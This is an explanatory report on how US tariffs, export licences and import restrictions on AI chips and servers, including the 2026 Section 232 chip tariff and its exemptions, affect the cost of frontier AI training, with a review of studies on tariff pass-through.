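# How trade barriers on chips and servers affect the cost of training frontier AI models

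## How do AI chips reach a training cluster, and what is tariff pass-through?

Trade barriers on AI hardware are the taxes, licences and bans that governments apply when chips and servers cross a border. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them on machines whose most valuable parts come largely from Taiwan and South Korea. Trade barriers can therefore change what a model costs to make. The size of the change depends on which goods the barriers cover and which company in the supply chain ends up paying.

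This report concerns the cost of a frontier training run, the computation that produces a model at or near the leading level of capability. During the run, software repeatedly passes data through the model and adjusts its numerical parameters. This happens on a cluster of accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), hundreds of thousands of GPUs can work together as one computer. Accelerators reach the cluster inside AI servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. Chips make up most of a server's value, and up to 87% in data centers optimized for AI, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief by CSIS, a Washington think tank, with funding from a technology-industry association.

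### From a design to a finished accelerator

Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States but has no chip factories, so it pays the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to produce the silicon wafers that hold the computing dies. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. No tariff is due at this stage because tariffs apply to physical goods, and the design travels to Taiwan as data.

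Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the computing die and feed it data quickly. Only three companies make it in quantity. For the second quarter of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives the Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung 50% and 33% of the market, and the American firm Micron 18%. Nvidia buys memory from all three. When a stack is shipped from Korea to Taiwan, only Taiwan's customs could charge duty on it. A US tariff can apply only when the stack enters the United States as part of another product.

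The next step is packaging, which joins the computing dies and memory stacks on a single base. Nearly every major AI chip relies on TSMC's packaging technique, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona too, but in June 2026 TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, reported that many of them still had to go to Asia for packaging. TSMC plans to have its first Arizona packaging plant by 2029. Amkor, a packaging contractor, should begin advanced packaging nearby in early 2028, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona's Chip Supply Chain*. Until then, a die made in Phoenix may well cross the Pacific twice and re-enter the US through customs as part of an imported product.

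### From accelerator to server

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) traced the next part of the route in *Tariff Armageddon?*, written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. TSMC ships Nvidia's packaged GPUs to Foxconn or Wistron, two Taiwanese contract manufacturers, which mount them on circuit boards in Taiwan or Mexico. Foxconn and Wistron then sell the boards to Nvidia. Nvidia resells them to the companies that build them into servers and racks, and this is the first sale at Nvidia's own price.

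That order of sales affects the taxable value, because customs authorities ordinarily value goods at the price paid for them. If a server maker has already bought the board from Nvidia when the machine enters the United States, the taxable value includes Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia imports the board itself, at the price it paid Wistron, the taxable value may be much lower.

Taiwanese firms also dominate server assembly. In April 2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, put their share of the global server market at over 90%. They also have factories outside Taiwan. Patel and colleagues reported at the time that Foxconn assembled racks in Taiwan, Mexico and Texas, Quanta and Wistron in Taiwan and the United States, and Wiwynn in Mexico. Supermicro, an American company, did most of its assembly in the United States.

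Companies that design their own accelerators use a similar supply network, but with assembly in different places. Amazon's Trainium 2 chips were mounted on boards in Taiwan and assembled into racks in Mexico. Google's contractor Celestica had capacity to make TPU boards in Mexico and assembled the racks in the United States. A TPU on that route enters the country on a board, while a Trainium chip enters in a finished rack, so the two can fall under different tariff lines even though they do much the same job.

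Mexico mostly does final assembly. According to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, containers of Asian parts usually land at Los Angeles or Long Beach and reach a factory in Ciudad Juárez or another border city less than two days later. The finished racks, which can weigh more than two tonnes each, then go by truck to the United States. Most of their value comes from the imported parts. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that imports make up over 95% of the inputs in Mexican-made computers and electronics. A state official in Chihuahua told the *Financial Times* that 3–7% Mexican content per server was a realistic aim, compared with 39% for cars.

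Some of the hardware Mexico imports is already classified as servers at customs. Mexico imported $15.1 billion of servers from Taiwan in 2025 and $28.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026). These shipments avoid Mexican duty because the country's tariff framework excludes information-technology goods. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada sets no regional-content requirement for most AI servers, so a server full of Taiwanese chips can count as North American. This largely explains why shipments detour through Juárez.

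### At the US border

In 2025 the United States imported about $86 billion of servers from Taiwan and $80 billion from Mexico, according to CSIS. Mexico had supplied roughly 70% of US server imports between 2019 and 2022, before Taiwan's share grew. Trade has grown since, but estimates for 2026 differ. Mexico News Daily, citing the bank Banamex, reports imports of $72.2 billion from Taiwan and $60.4 billion from Mexico in the first half of the year. S&P Global Market Intelligence puts Mexico's total server exports in the same period at $82.9 billion, of which about $78 billion would have gone to the United States if it took its usual 94%. The gap may come from different product definitions. These totals include all servers, so they are a better guide to the scale of the trade than to the amount of AI hardware.

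About four-fifths of the chips that enter the United States arrive inside other goods. CSIS infers that the country takes in about 15% of the world's chips, but only about 3% appear in the trade data as chips. Servers carried about 72% of GPU imports by value in 2025. *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an October 2025 analysis by the economics newsletter Apricitas, found the same pattern in imports from Taiwan, where most GPUs are built into computers before they are shipped.

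Customs classifies goods by their form, so the same accelerator can face different duties depending on how far it has been assembled when it arrives. Bare integrated circuits fall under heading 8542 of the tariff schedule, assembled servers under 8471.50, some of Nvidia's multi-GPU baseboards under 8471.80, and the boards for its GB200 systems under 8473.30, which also covers other computer parts. A tariff on loose chips alone would not cover most accelerators and would give companies a reason to finish more of the assembly abroad. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* raised this problem in August 2025.

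US customs collects any duty from the importer of record, the company legally responsible for the entry. Depending on the sales contract, that could be the server maker's American subsidiary, the cloud company that ordered the machine, or Nvidia, so the importer may not be the company that will use the chips. In the *Segment Information* note to its accounts, Nvidia counts server makers and distributors among its "direct customers" and many cloud companies and AI developers as "indirect customers" who buy through them. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Customers headquartered in Taiwan brought in $42.3 billion, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from them traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe.

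The server goes from the port or truck crossing to a data center. The developer of a frontier model may own the machines there, as Google does with its TPUs, or rent them from a cloud company at an hourly price per accelerator. A developer who rents never files a customs entry, so a tariff can raise its costs only through the rental price.

### Tariffs, export licences and import restrictions

A tariff is a tax on goods entering a country. It raises the price of each server but doesn't limit how many a company can buy.

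An export licence is permission from the exporting country's government to sell a product abroad. The government can refuse it, cap the quantity or attach conditions. In August 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. When it extended the requirement to the less powerful H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that now exceeded demand. That charge was a cost of the trade barrier, even though it was not a customs duty.

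Under an import restriction, the buyer's government blocks the goods or presses its companies not to order them. The Chinese government has discouraged customers from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-center products, even versions Nvidia designed to comply with US rules.

Licences and import restrictions have no stated rate, so economists compare them with tariffs by working out a tariff equivalent, the tariff rate that would raise the price by as much as the ban, quota or licence rule does. Where a ban cuts off all legal supply, the tariff equivalent can be very large, and it depends on what buyers pay for smuggled chips or substitutes.

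A single product can face all of these barriers. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of its H200 accelerator to specific customers in China. The licence requires each chip to pass an inspection in the United States first, so a chip shipped from Asia enters the country on its way to China and is subject to a 25% tariff. When Nvidia filed its annual report that month, it did not know whether China would let the chips in, and it had earned nothing from the programme.

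### Pass-through and incidence

Suppose a foreign company sells a good to an American buyer for $100, and the United States then imposes a 25% tariff. If the exporter keeps its price at $100, the duty is $25 and the buyer pays $125, so the buyer bears the whole tariff. If the exporter cuts its price to $80, the duty is $20 and the buyer still pays $100, so the exporter bears it.

Pass-through is the share of a tariff that shows up as a higher price for the buyer, duty included. It equals the rise in the buyer's price divided by the tariff rate times the original price, here $25.

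| Price the exporter receives | Duty at 25% | Buyer pays | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $25.00 | $125.00 | 100% |
| $90 | $22.50 | $112.50 | 50% |
| $80 | $20.00 | $100.00 | 0% |

The left-hand column is the ex-tariff price, and much of the research on tariffs is about whether that price changes. An exporter can cancel a 25% tariff by cutting its price only 20%, because the duty applies to the reduced price. In the middle row, pass-through is 50%, but the buyer's extra $12.50 is about 56% of the $22.50 that the government collects. Both percentages are correct, but they measure slightly different things and are easy to confuse.

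Pass-through also has to be measured against the price the good would have had without the tariff, which nobody observes. For AI hardware, last year's price is a poor estimate of that price. CNAS reports that some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025 as demand outpaced supply, so a server that costs more after a new tariff might have cost more anyway.

Tariff incidence is a broader concept than pass-through and describes who bears a tariff economically, regardless of who pays it at customs. The importer of record pays the tariff but can recover some of it from its supplier, through a lower ex-tariff price, or from its customer, through a higher resale price. Nvidia, which would pay the tariff in the H200 case, warned investors that it "may not be able to pass along all or any of the tariff" to its Chinese customers. Whatever it could not pass along would come out of its own revenue.

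A training run involves several such bargains in a row. If a server maker imports a machine, pays the duty and adds the full amount to a cloud company's bill, pass-through to the cloud company is 100%. The developer that rents the machine may still pay nothing extra for a while if it signed a fixed-price contract before the tariff took effect.

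## What duties do AI chips and servers pay today?

As of 6 December 2026, the tariff on an AI server bound for a large US data center is usually low or zero. The ordinary US duty on computers and chips is zero under a 1996 World Trade Organization agreement, and most of this hardware is exempt from the tariffs the Trump administration has added since early 2025. The exemptions are spread across several laws, and the president could end some of them by signing an order. Tariffs often do apply to other parts of a data center, such as steel, cooling equipment and power supplies.

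### The April 2025 exemption

In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign threats. The rate for Taiwan was 32% at first and 20% from August. The original order exempted semiconductors but not computers, so importers would have owed duty on a server, including the GPUs inside it, even though a GPU imported separately was exempt. On 11 April Trump widened the exemption to a list of electronics that included tariff codes 8471 (computers, including servers) and 8473.30 (computer parts, including circuit boards).

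Without that decision, importers would have owed about $17 billion in duties, at a 20% rate, on the $86 billion of servers that CSIS counted as imports from Taiwan in 2025. This assumes companies would still have bought them.

The exemption applied only to the worldwide tariffs. Trump had used the same law to impose separate duties on goods from Mexico, Canada and China, and those had no general exemption for computers. A Mexican server avoided a 25% duty only if it qualified under the North American trade agreement. The two main supply routes were therefore both duty-free in 2025, but under separate rules, and a change in either rule could have shifted orders from one country to the other.

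### The 25% chip tariff of January 2026

President Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, and on products containing them, from 15 January 2026. He did so in Proclamation 11002, printed in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff rests on Section 232, a 1962 law that lets the president impose tariffs on national-security grounds. The Commerce Department had opened a Section 232 investigation of chips in April 2025 and sent Trump its findings in December.

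The tariff applies to a product only if it falls under one of three customs codes, contains a chip within one of two performance ranges, and is not for an exempt use. The codes are 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, which cover servers, multi-GPU baseboards and computer boards. Bare chips are not covered, so this tariff has the opposite gap from the one CSIS worried about in 2025.

The performance windows are very small. The proclamation's annex scores each chip on total processing performance, a measure that US export controls also use. The score is the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The tariff covers a chip if

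- its score is between 14,000 and 17,500 and its memory bandwidth is between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, or
- its score is between 20,800 and 21,100 and its memory bandwidth is between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can exchange data with its memory. The manufacturers' published specifications give these results for four well-known accelerators:

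| Accelerator | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The 25% tariff doesn't cover the B200, which is newer and much faster than the H200, because the chip is too powerful. Nvidia's GB200 systems use the same generation of chip and aren't covered for the same reason. This is true regardless of what a developer uses them for or how large the data center is.

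The law firm White & Case inferred in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the tariff's windows single out H200 and MI325X chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. That would explain the windows' odd boundaries.

### How a data center qualifies for the exemption

The proclamation exempts chips inside the windows for seven kinds of use in the United States: data centers, repairs and replacements, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry outside data centers, and the public sector. The commerce secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the domestic technology supply chain.

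The annex counts a facility as a US data center only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of "new load" dedicated to AI training, inference (running a finished model), simulation or the generation of synthetic data. An eight-GPU H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power roughly 78,000 H200 chips, before allowing for cooling. The definition leaves some questions open, such as whether several buildings on one campus count as a single facility and whether new servers in an old building create new load.

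An importer supplying a smaller site would have to claim another exempt use. "Research and development" might cover a training cluster, since the annex defines it to include the systematic application of knowledge to produce useful services or methods. "Startup" takes its definition from securities law and covers companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion, subject to some further conditions. The largest AI developers have too much revenue to qualify.

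The January customs instructions also did not explain how an importer should prove any of this. White & Case pointed out that customs usually requires records of actual use for similar exemptions, such as the one for farm machinery. The accounting firm EY (2026) advised importers to watch for a certification requirement. Proof could be difficult for a server maker that imports machines before it knows which building they will go into.

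Companies that do owe the tariff have few ways to reduce it. US law normally allows drawback, a refund of duty when the importer exports the goods again, but the Federal Register text rules it out for this tariff. Otherwise, a company could import an H200 for testing, send it to China and reclaim the 25%. Foreign-trade zones, where companies can store or process goods before formally importing them, don't help much either. The importer must lock in a covered product's tariff treatment when the product enters the zone, so processing it there into something with a lower duty doesn't reduce the tariff.

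### After the Supreme Court ruling

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The decision ended the worldwide tariffs of April 2025 and the separate emergency duties on Mexico, Canada and China. It did not affect the 25% chip tariff, which was imposed under Section 232. AI servers were already exempt from most of the emergency tariffs, so the ruling reduced duties more on the parts around them. For example, White & Case noted in January that goods from China were subject to a 10% emergency duty even on top of the chip tariff.

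Trump replaced part of the lost revenue with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits an import surcharge for up to 150 days unless Congress extends it. The surcharge was added to normal duties and ran until 24 July, according to *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣* (張, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The White House exempted goods that qualified under the North American trade agreement and certain electronics.

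On the day the surcharge lapsed, the administration introduced new duties under Section 301 of the same 1974 act, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) respond to unfair foreign practices after an investigation. The action concerns 60 economies that, in the administration's view, fail to keep out goods made with forced labor. The rates for much of Asia are 10% to 12.5% (Hsiao, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*, DIGITIMES, 2026). For "certain goods" from Taiwan the rate is 10%, as Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs*.

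It is less certain how much AI hardware these duties spare. Hsiao counted electronics exporters among the industries affected. But a month later, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) still treated servers as shielded from tariffs, and it would probably have mentioned a 10% duty on Taiwanese servers if there were one. Most likely, finished servers remain exempt from the duties while many separate components are subject to them.

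Chips made in China face a 50% duty that grew out of a 2018 Section 301 investigation. In a separate case about China's chip industry, USTR set an additional duty at 0% until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate that USTR has yet to announce (Thompson Hine, *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation*, 2026). The additional duty covers chapters 28, 38 and 85 of the tariff schedule. Servers fall under chapter 84, so it does not apply to a Chinese chip that arrives inside a Taiwanese server. The duties on Chinese chips matter little for frontier accelerators, because TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan.

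### Where a server comes from, and what it is worth

A server's country of origin can depend on which tariff the importer is calculating. The North American trade agreement has its own lenient origin rules for most AI servers. For Section 301 duties, customs officers use an older test called substantial transformation, in which they decide whether the work done in a country turned the imported parts into a new article with a different name, character or use.

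A rack assembled in Ciudad Juárez from finished Taiwanese boards may count as North American under the trade agreement. It may still count as Taiwanese for Section 301 if customs decides that fitting boards into a rack is too simple to create a new article. Customs settles such questions case by case, so a company that moves final assembly to Mexico can't assume that it will avoid every tariff on Taiwanese goods.

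The 25% chip tariff applies to qualifying products "of all countries", including servers that would otherwise enter duty-free under a trade agreement.

The duty owed also depends on which sale in the supply chain sets the customs value. Suppose a contract manufacturer sells a set of boards to a chip designer for $100,000, and the designer sells them to a server maker for $250,000. These figures are invented, but a large markup at that point in the chain is realistic. A 25% tariff would be $25,000 on the manufacturer's price and $62,500 on the designer's. The lower duty is only 10% of the $250,000 that the server maker pays.

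Under the US "first sale" rule, an importer may base the duty on the lower price from an earlier sale in the supply chain if the buyer and seller in that sale dealt at arm's length and the goods were clearly destined for the United States at the time. The importer needs the paperwork from that sale, which a supplier with a large profit margin may not want to share.

A buyer can't lower a server's dutiable value by giving the factory the GPUs free of charge, because customs adds their value back as an "assist". Design work also counts as an assist, but only if it was done outside the United States. Much of an accelerator's value comes from engineering that Nvidia does in California, so a tariff on the factory price might not cover a good part of what the buyer is paying for.

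If a server contains an H200 and has no exempt use, the 25% duty applies to the whole machine, including its processors, memory, power supplies and case. US-made silicon may have a small advantage. The proclamation keeps most of the tariff schedule's special provisions for returning American goods, and one of these lets an importer deduct the value of US components from an article assembled abroad. A die made in Phoenix and packaged in Taiwan might qualify, depending on how customs regards the packaging work.

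As long as the tariff rate on a server is zero, its customs value does not affect the duty owed. Under a broad chip tariff, the valuation rules could matter almost as much as the rate.

### What importers have actually paid

So many goods are exempt that the statutory rate, the one written in the law or proclamation, is a poor guide to the duties importers pay. Economists also look at the actual rate, which is duties collected divided by the value of imports.

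The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected almost none of the 25% chip tariff on them, according to Hsiao. A 25% duty on all of them would have been $35.8 billion. The import total is plausible given that Banamex counted $132.6 billion of servers from Taiwan and Mexico alone.

The data-center exemption, which Hsiao credits for the missing revenue, is probably only part of the explanation. Most of the imported machines would have fallen outside the two performance windows anyway, since they contained either newer accelerators such as the GB200 or no accelerator at all. Removing only the exemption would mainly tax H200 and MI325X systems. To tax the machines companies are buying for frontier training now, the administration would also have to redraw the windows.

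The rest of a data center gets much less relief. Section 232 tariffs apply to steel, aluminum and copper and to many products made from them, and in 2025 the administration raised the rate on most of these metals to 50%. These tariffs affect structural steel, cable, pipework and some power distribution and cooling equipment. Many Chinese goods, including many of the power supplies, fans and batteries that a data center needs, also still face the Section 301 duties from Trump's first term. *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, puts those duties at roughly 25%.

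In August Trump also signed a 15% duty on polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make chip wafers and solar panels. It takes effect on 4 December 2026. *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026) reported that chip-related companies with US investments could obtain exemptions. Most AI chips start as wafers in Taiwan, so the duty doesn't apply to them. It could affect American factories more, because they have to import some of their materials.

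### Phase 2

Proclamation 11002 set out a two-phase plan. Phase 1 consists of the narrow 25% tariff and a round of trade negotiations. Phase 2 would be a wider tariff on semiconductors and products containing them, at a rate the proclamation calls "significant". It would include an offset for companies that invest in US chip production and parts of its supply chain.

By 6 December 2026 the administration had not announced a Phase 2 tariff, but it could do so quickly because the commerce secretary has already found that chip imports threaten national security. Section 232 also lets the president take other action if negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days, a deadline that passed in July. White & Case concluded that a wider tariff would need a new proclamation, but it would not need a vote in Congress.

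The proclamation also required the commerce secretary to update Trump by 1 July on the market for data-center chips, to help him decide whether to change the tariff. The government had still not published that update at the end of August, according to Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. The secretary may still have met the deadline, because the proclamation requires only a briefing to the president, which could have been private.

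At the same time, *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that a wider tariff under discussion would cover consumer electronics and servers. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a CNBC interview that the administration wanted a broad tariff and would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). He also said that companies producing elsewhere should expect to pay for access to the American market (Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*, in China's *Global Times*).

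Trump went further on 4 December, saying after a groundbreaking ceremony for TSMC's expansion in Arizona that companies without US factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). A 300% tariff would quadruple a good's price if the exporter didn't lower its own price. Trump gave no such rate for chips specifically, so the remark is better evidence of pressure on foreign chipmakers than of what Phase 2 will contain.

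The offset is the hardest part of the plan to assess because the administration has not explained what counts as investment. In August, SK Hynix broke ground on a $4 billion plant in Indiana that will package high-bandwidth memory, with mass production planned for the second half of 2029. The memory chips could still come from Korea. SK Hynix might import much of its memory duty-free if packaging alone qualified for relief, but it would have a far weaker claim if the administration required wafer production. Its subsidiary Solidigm has dropped a plan to spend about $45 billion on two New York factories for flash memory, the kind used for storage. Lee links that decision to Washington's failure to approve shipments of chipmaking equipment to Solidigm's factory in China.

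The government also has to decide when relief begins. A chip plant takes years to build, so a company that could claim the offset only after opening its plant would pay the tariff throughout construction. The company would pay less if it got relief on promising to build, but the government would then need a way to recover the duty if the company never built the plant.

### The excess-capacity case

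USTR is preparing more duties under Section 301. In March 2026 it began investigating whether 16 economies support more manufacturing than their markets can absorb. On 25 November USTR (2026) announced findings against 14 of them, including Taiwan, South Korea, China, Japan and the European Union. It has not yet made a finding on Mexico.

The proposed cap for Taiwan and South Korea is 15%, including any normal duty. News reports also mention 25% for both countries because USTR set higher headline rates but would limit them to the levels in existing trade agreements. 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, describes 15% as the main plan for Taiwan and 25% as the fallback.

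The draft would exempt most AI hardware. It excludes goods already under Section 232 tariffs, including semiconductors. Its annex for Taiwan also exempts servers, processing units, networking switches and chips, whatever their use. Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers shipped on their own are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft.

Under the draft, a Taiwanese company could ship a complete rack, with its power supplies and cooling installed, and owe nothing. If it sent the same parts to Texas for an American factory to assemble, it could owe 15% on the power and cooling equipment. For those components, the draft rewards companies for doing more of the work abroad, which seems contrary to the tariff's purpose. 羅 notes that companies can still ask USTR to exempt more products.

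None of these duties was in effect on 6 December. Written comments and requests to speak are due by 5 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), and hearings begin on 25 January. Taiwan's public broadcaster reported that the vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, expects a final rate in early 2027 (郭, *美公布產能過剩301調查 擬對台課稅15%不疊加MFN*, 2026).

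### The Taiwan quota

In a memorandum signed in January 2026, the United States promised Taiwan relief from any wider chip tariff, tying duty-free imports to investment in American factories. While a Taiwanese company is building a chip plant in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a plant to process 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

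The US government has put only some of the memorandum into effect. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) on 28 May reduced tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and wood products. It did not address the chip quota, as NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* reported, and a broader trade agreement signed in February had not entered into force. The delay costs chip buyers little for now, because the existing chip tariff barely affects them.

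If Phase 2 arrives, the allowance will be hard to apply to AI servers. TSMC would earn it by building factories in Arizona, but TSMC rarely imports AI servers, and its chips make up only part of their value. The allowance would lower the cost of servers only if TSMC could pass it on to the companies that import them, and if customs had a way to calculate how much wafer capacity corresponds to a finished server.

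## How much of recent tariffs did buyers pay?

Most economists who have studied the US tariffs of 2018–2019 and 2025 find that American buyers paid between 80% and 100% of them. Two studies from 2026 found much lower shares, 53% for the 2025 tariffs and about 60% for the 2018–2019 tariffs. A 25% tariff raises the price of an imported machine by about 24% if buyers pay 95% of the tariff, but by only about 13% if they pay 53%.

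### How economists estimate pass-through

To isolate the effect of a tariff, economists compare goods whose tariffs rose by different amounts. The US Census Bureau publishes the value, quantity and duty of each month's imports, broken down by country and by about 19,000 product codes. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, run a fairly standard regression on these data:

Δ ln(price including duty) = β × Δ ln(1 + tariff rate) + product-period effect + country effect + error

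Δ ln is the change in the natural logarithm from one period to the next, which is roughly the percentage change. The coefficient β is the estimated pass-through. Some economists instead put the price excluding the tariff on the left side of the equation. This lowers the coefficient by exactly 1, so a result of −0.10 means 90% pass-through.

Suppose the United States puts a new 20% tariff on desk lamps from China and a 10% tariff on similar lamps from Vietnam. With full pass-through, Chinese lamps become about 9% more expensive relative to Vietnamese ones (1.20 ÷ 1.10), and β is 1. If the relative price doesn't change, β is 0.

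The product-period effect absorbs anything that changes the price of all imported lamps at once, such as the cost of aluminum. It also absorbs part of the tariffs' effect. If Chinese and Vietnamese factories both cut their prices by 5% because Americans are buying fewer lamps, the regression won't measure that cut.

Itskhoki (2026), in *Discussion of "Tariffs in 2025"*, applies the same point to the exchange rate. A broad tariff should strengthen the dollar by about half the tariff increase, or roughly 3.5% for the 2025 tariffs, which could make all imports cheaper without showing up in β. The dollar instead fell in 2025, which economists still find puzzling. Leaving out the exchange rate probably matters little for prices in the short run, because most exporters to the United States don't adjust their dollar prices much when currencies move. Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence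 of Tariffs*, estimate that about 8% of an exchange-rate change reached US import prices that year.

Estimates also depend on the price data used. Most studies use unit values, the value of a shipment category divided by the quantity. These exist for every product and country, but they change whenever the mix of goods changes. If importers buy fewer basic servers and more AI servers, the average value per server rises even if no seller has raised a price.

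The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) avoids this problem in its import price indices by tracking the prices of the same goods, at fixed quality, over time. But the indices cover broad sectors and a limited number of countries, so economists have far fewer comparisons. The indices also can't measure what buyers save by switching to a cheaper supplier, because they follow the same goods.

### The tariff importers actually faced

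In 2025 the actual tariff rate was far below the statutory rate. Gopinath and Neiman put the average statutory rate at 27.4% and the actual rate at 14.1% at the end of September. In November the rates were about 27% and 13%, according to NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026). In 2018–2019 the gap between the two rates never exceeded two percentage points.

Gopinath and Neiman attribute the gap to four causes. One is shipping time, because new tariffs often exempted goods already at sea. Importers of British pumps shipped by sea paid less than half of the new 10% rate in April 2025 and the full rate by May. Importers of the same pumps from Japan, which came through the Panama Canal, did not pay the full rate until June. The other three causes are exemptions for particular products and companies, evasion and uneven enforcement, and wider use of the North American trade agreement. Importers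 claimed that agreement's benefits for nearly 90% of Canadian and Mexican goods by September, up from less than half in 2024.

Exemptions made the gap between statutory and actual tariff rates especially wide for electronics. The statutory rate on semiconductors was 24%, but the actual rate was 9%. For all goods from Taiwan, the rates were 28% and 8%. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that 57% of all US imports, including computers and telecommunications equipment, still entered duty-free in December 2025.

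The size of the gap between the statutory and actual tariff rates depends on how each is defined. Gopinath and Neiman define the statutory rate as the highest rate anyone paid on each product from each country in each month, so every exemption widens the gap. In *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (August 2026), Amiti, Heise and Weinstein used the legal texts and got a statutory rate that peaked at about 16%. Estimates of the actual rate also vary. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal calculate 9.6% for December 2025 using that month's imports and 12.5% using the 2024 mix of imports. The first figure is lower partly because buyers had moved away from the goods with the highest tariffs.

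Pass-through estimates only make sense when applied to the actual tariff rate. Taiwan's actual rate rose by 7.5 points, which at 94% pass-through implies that its goods became about 7% more expensive for American buyers. Using the statutory rate instead would imply an increase of about 26%.

Many studies still use the statutory rate to keep errors in import values from distorting β. The import value is used to calculate both the price (value divided by quantity) and the actual tariff rate (duty divided by value), so an error in it would push the two in opposite directions. These studies therefore estimate β using only the part of the change in the actual rate that changes in the statutory rate can predict.

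### The evidence for high pass-through

Amiti, Redding and Weinstein produced one of the first estimates in 2019. They compared twelve-month changes in prices excluding tariffs with changes in tariffs and found that foreign exporters had not lowered their prices at all. In *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026), Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues repeated the analysis for the New York Fed with data up to November 2025. They found that buyers paid 94% of the tariffs from January to August, 92% in September and October, and 86% in November.

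Three studies found that buyers paid all or nearly all of the cost of recent tariffs. According to Martin Plaut's *New research shows it is Americans who are paying for Trump's tariffs* (2026), *America's Own Goal* (2026), by Hinz and colleagues at the Kiel Institute, a German research center, used shipment records covering more than 25 million transactions worth nearly $4 trillion and found that US buyers bore 96% of the cost. *U.S. Import Tariffs in 2025* (Azzimonti and Titcomb, 2026), from the Richmond Fed, calculated tariff rates from the duties that customs collected and found pass-through to buyers close to 100%. *Tariff Pass-Through and Import Reallocation* (Ahn, Rotunno and Ruta, 2026), an IMF working paper, compared the same product from different countries and found full pass-through.

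| Study | Tariffs covered | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Amiti, Redding and Weinstein | 2018–2019 | 100% |
| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | 2018–2019 | 87% |
| Gopinath and Neiman | 2018–2019 | 80% |
| Ahn and colleagues | February–December 2025 | 100% |
| Azzimonti and Titcomb | 2025 | Close to 100% |
| *America's Own Goal* | 2025 | 96% |
| Gopinath and Neiman | 2025, to September | 94% |
| Amiti and colleagues | January–August 2025 | 94% |
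| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | 2025, to November | 90% |

The published version of Gopinath and Neiman's *The Incidence of Tariffs* lowers their 2025 figure slightly, to 92%.

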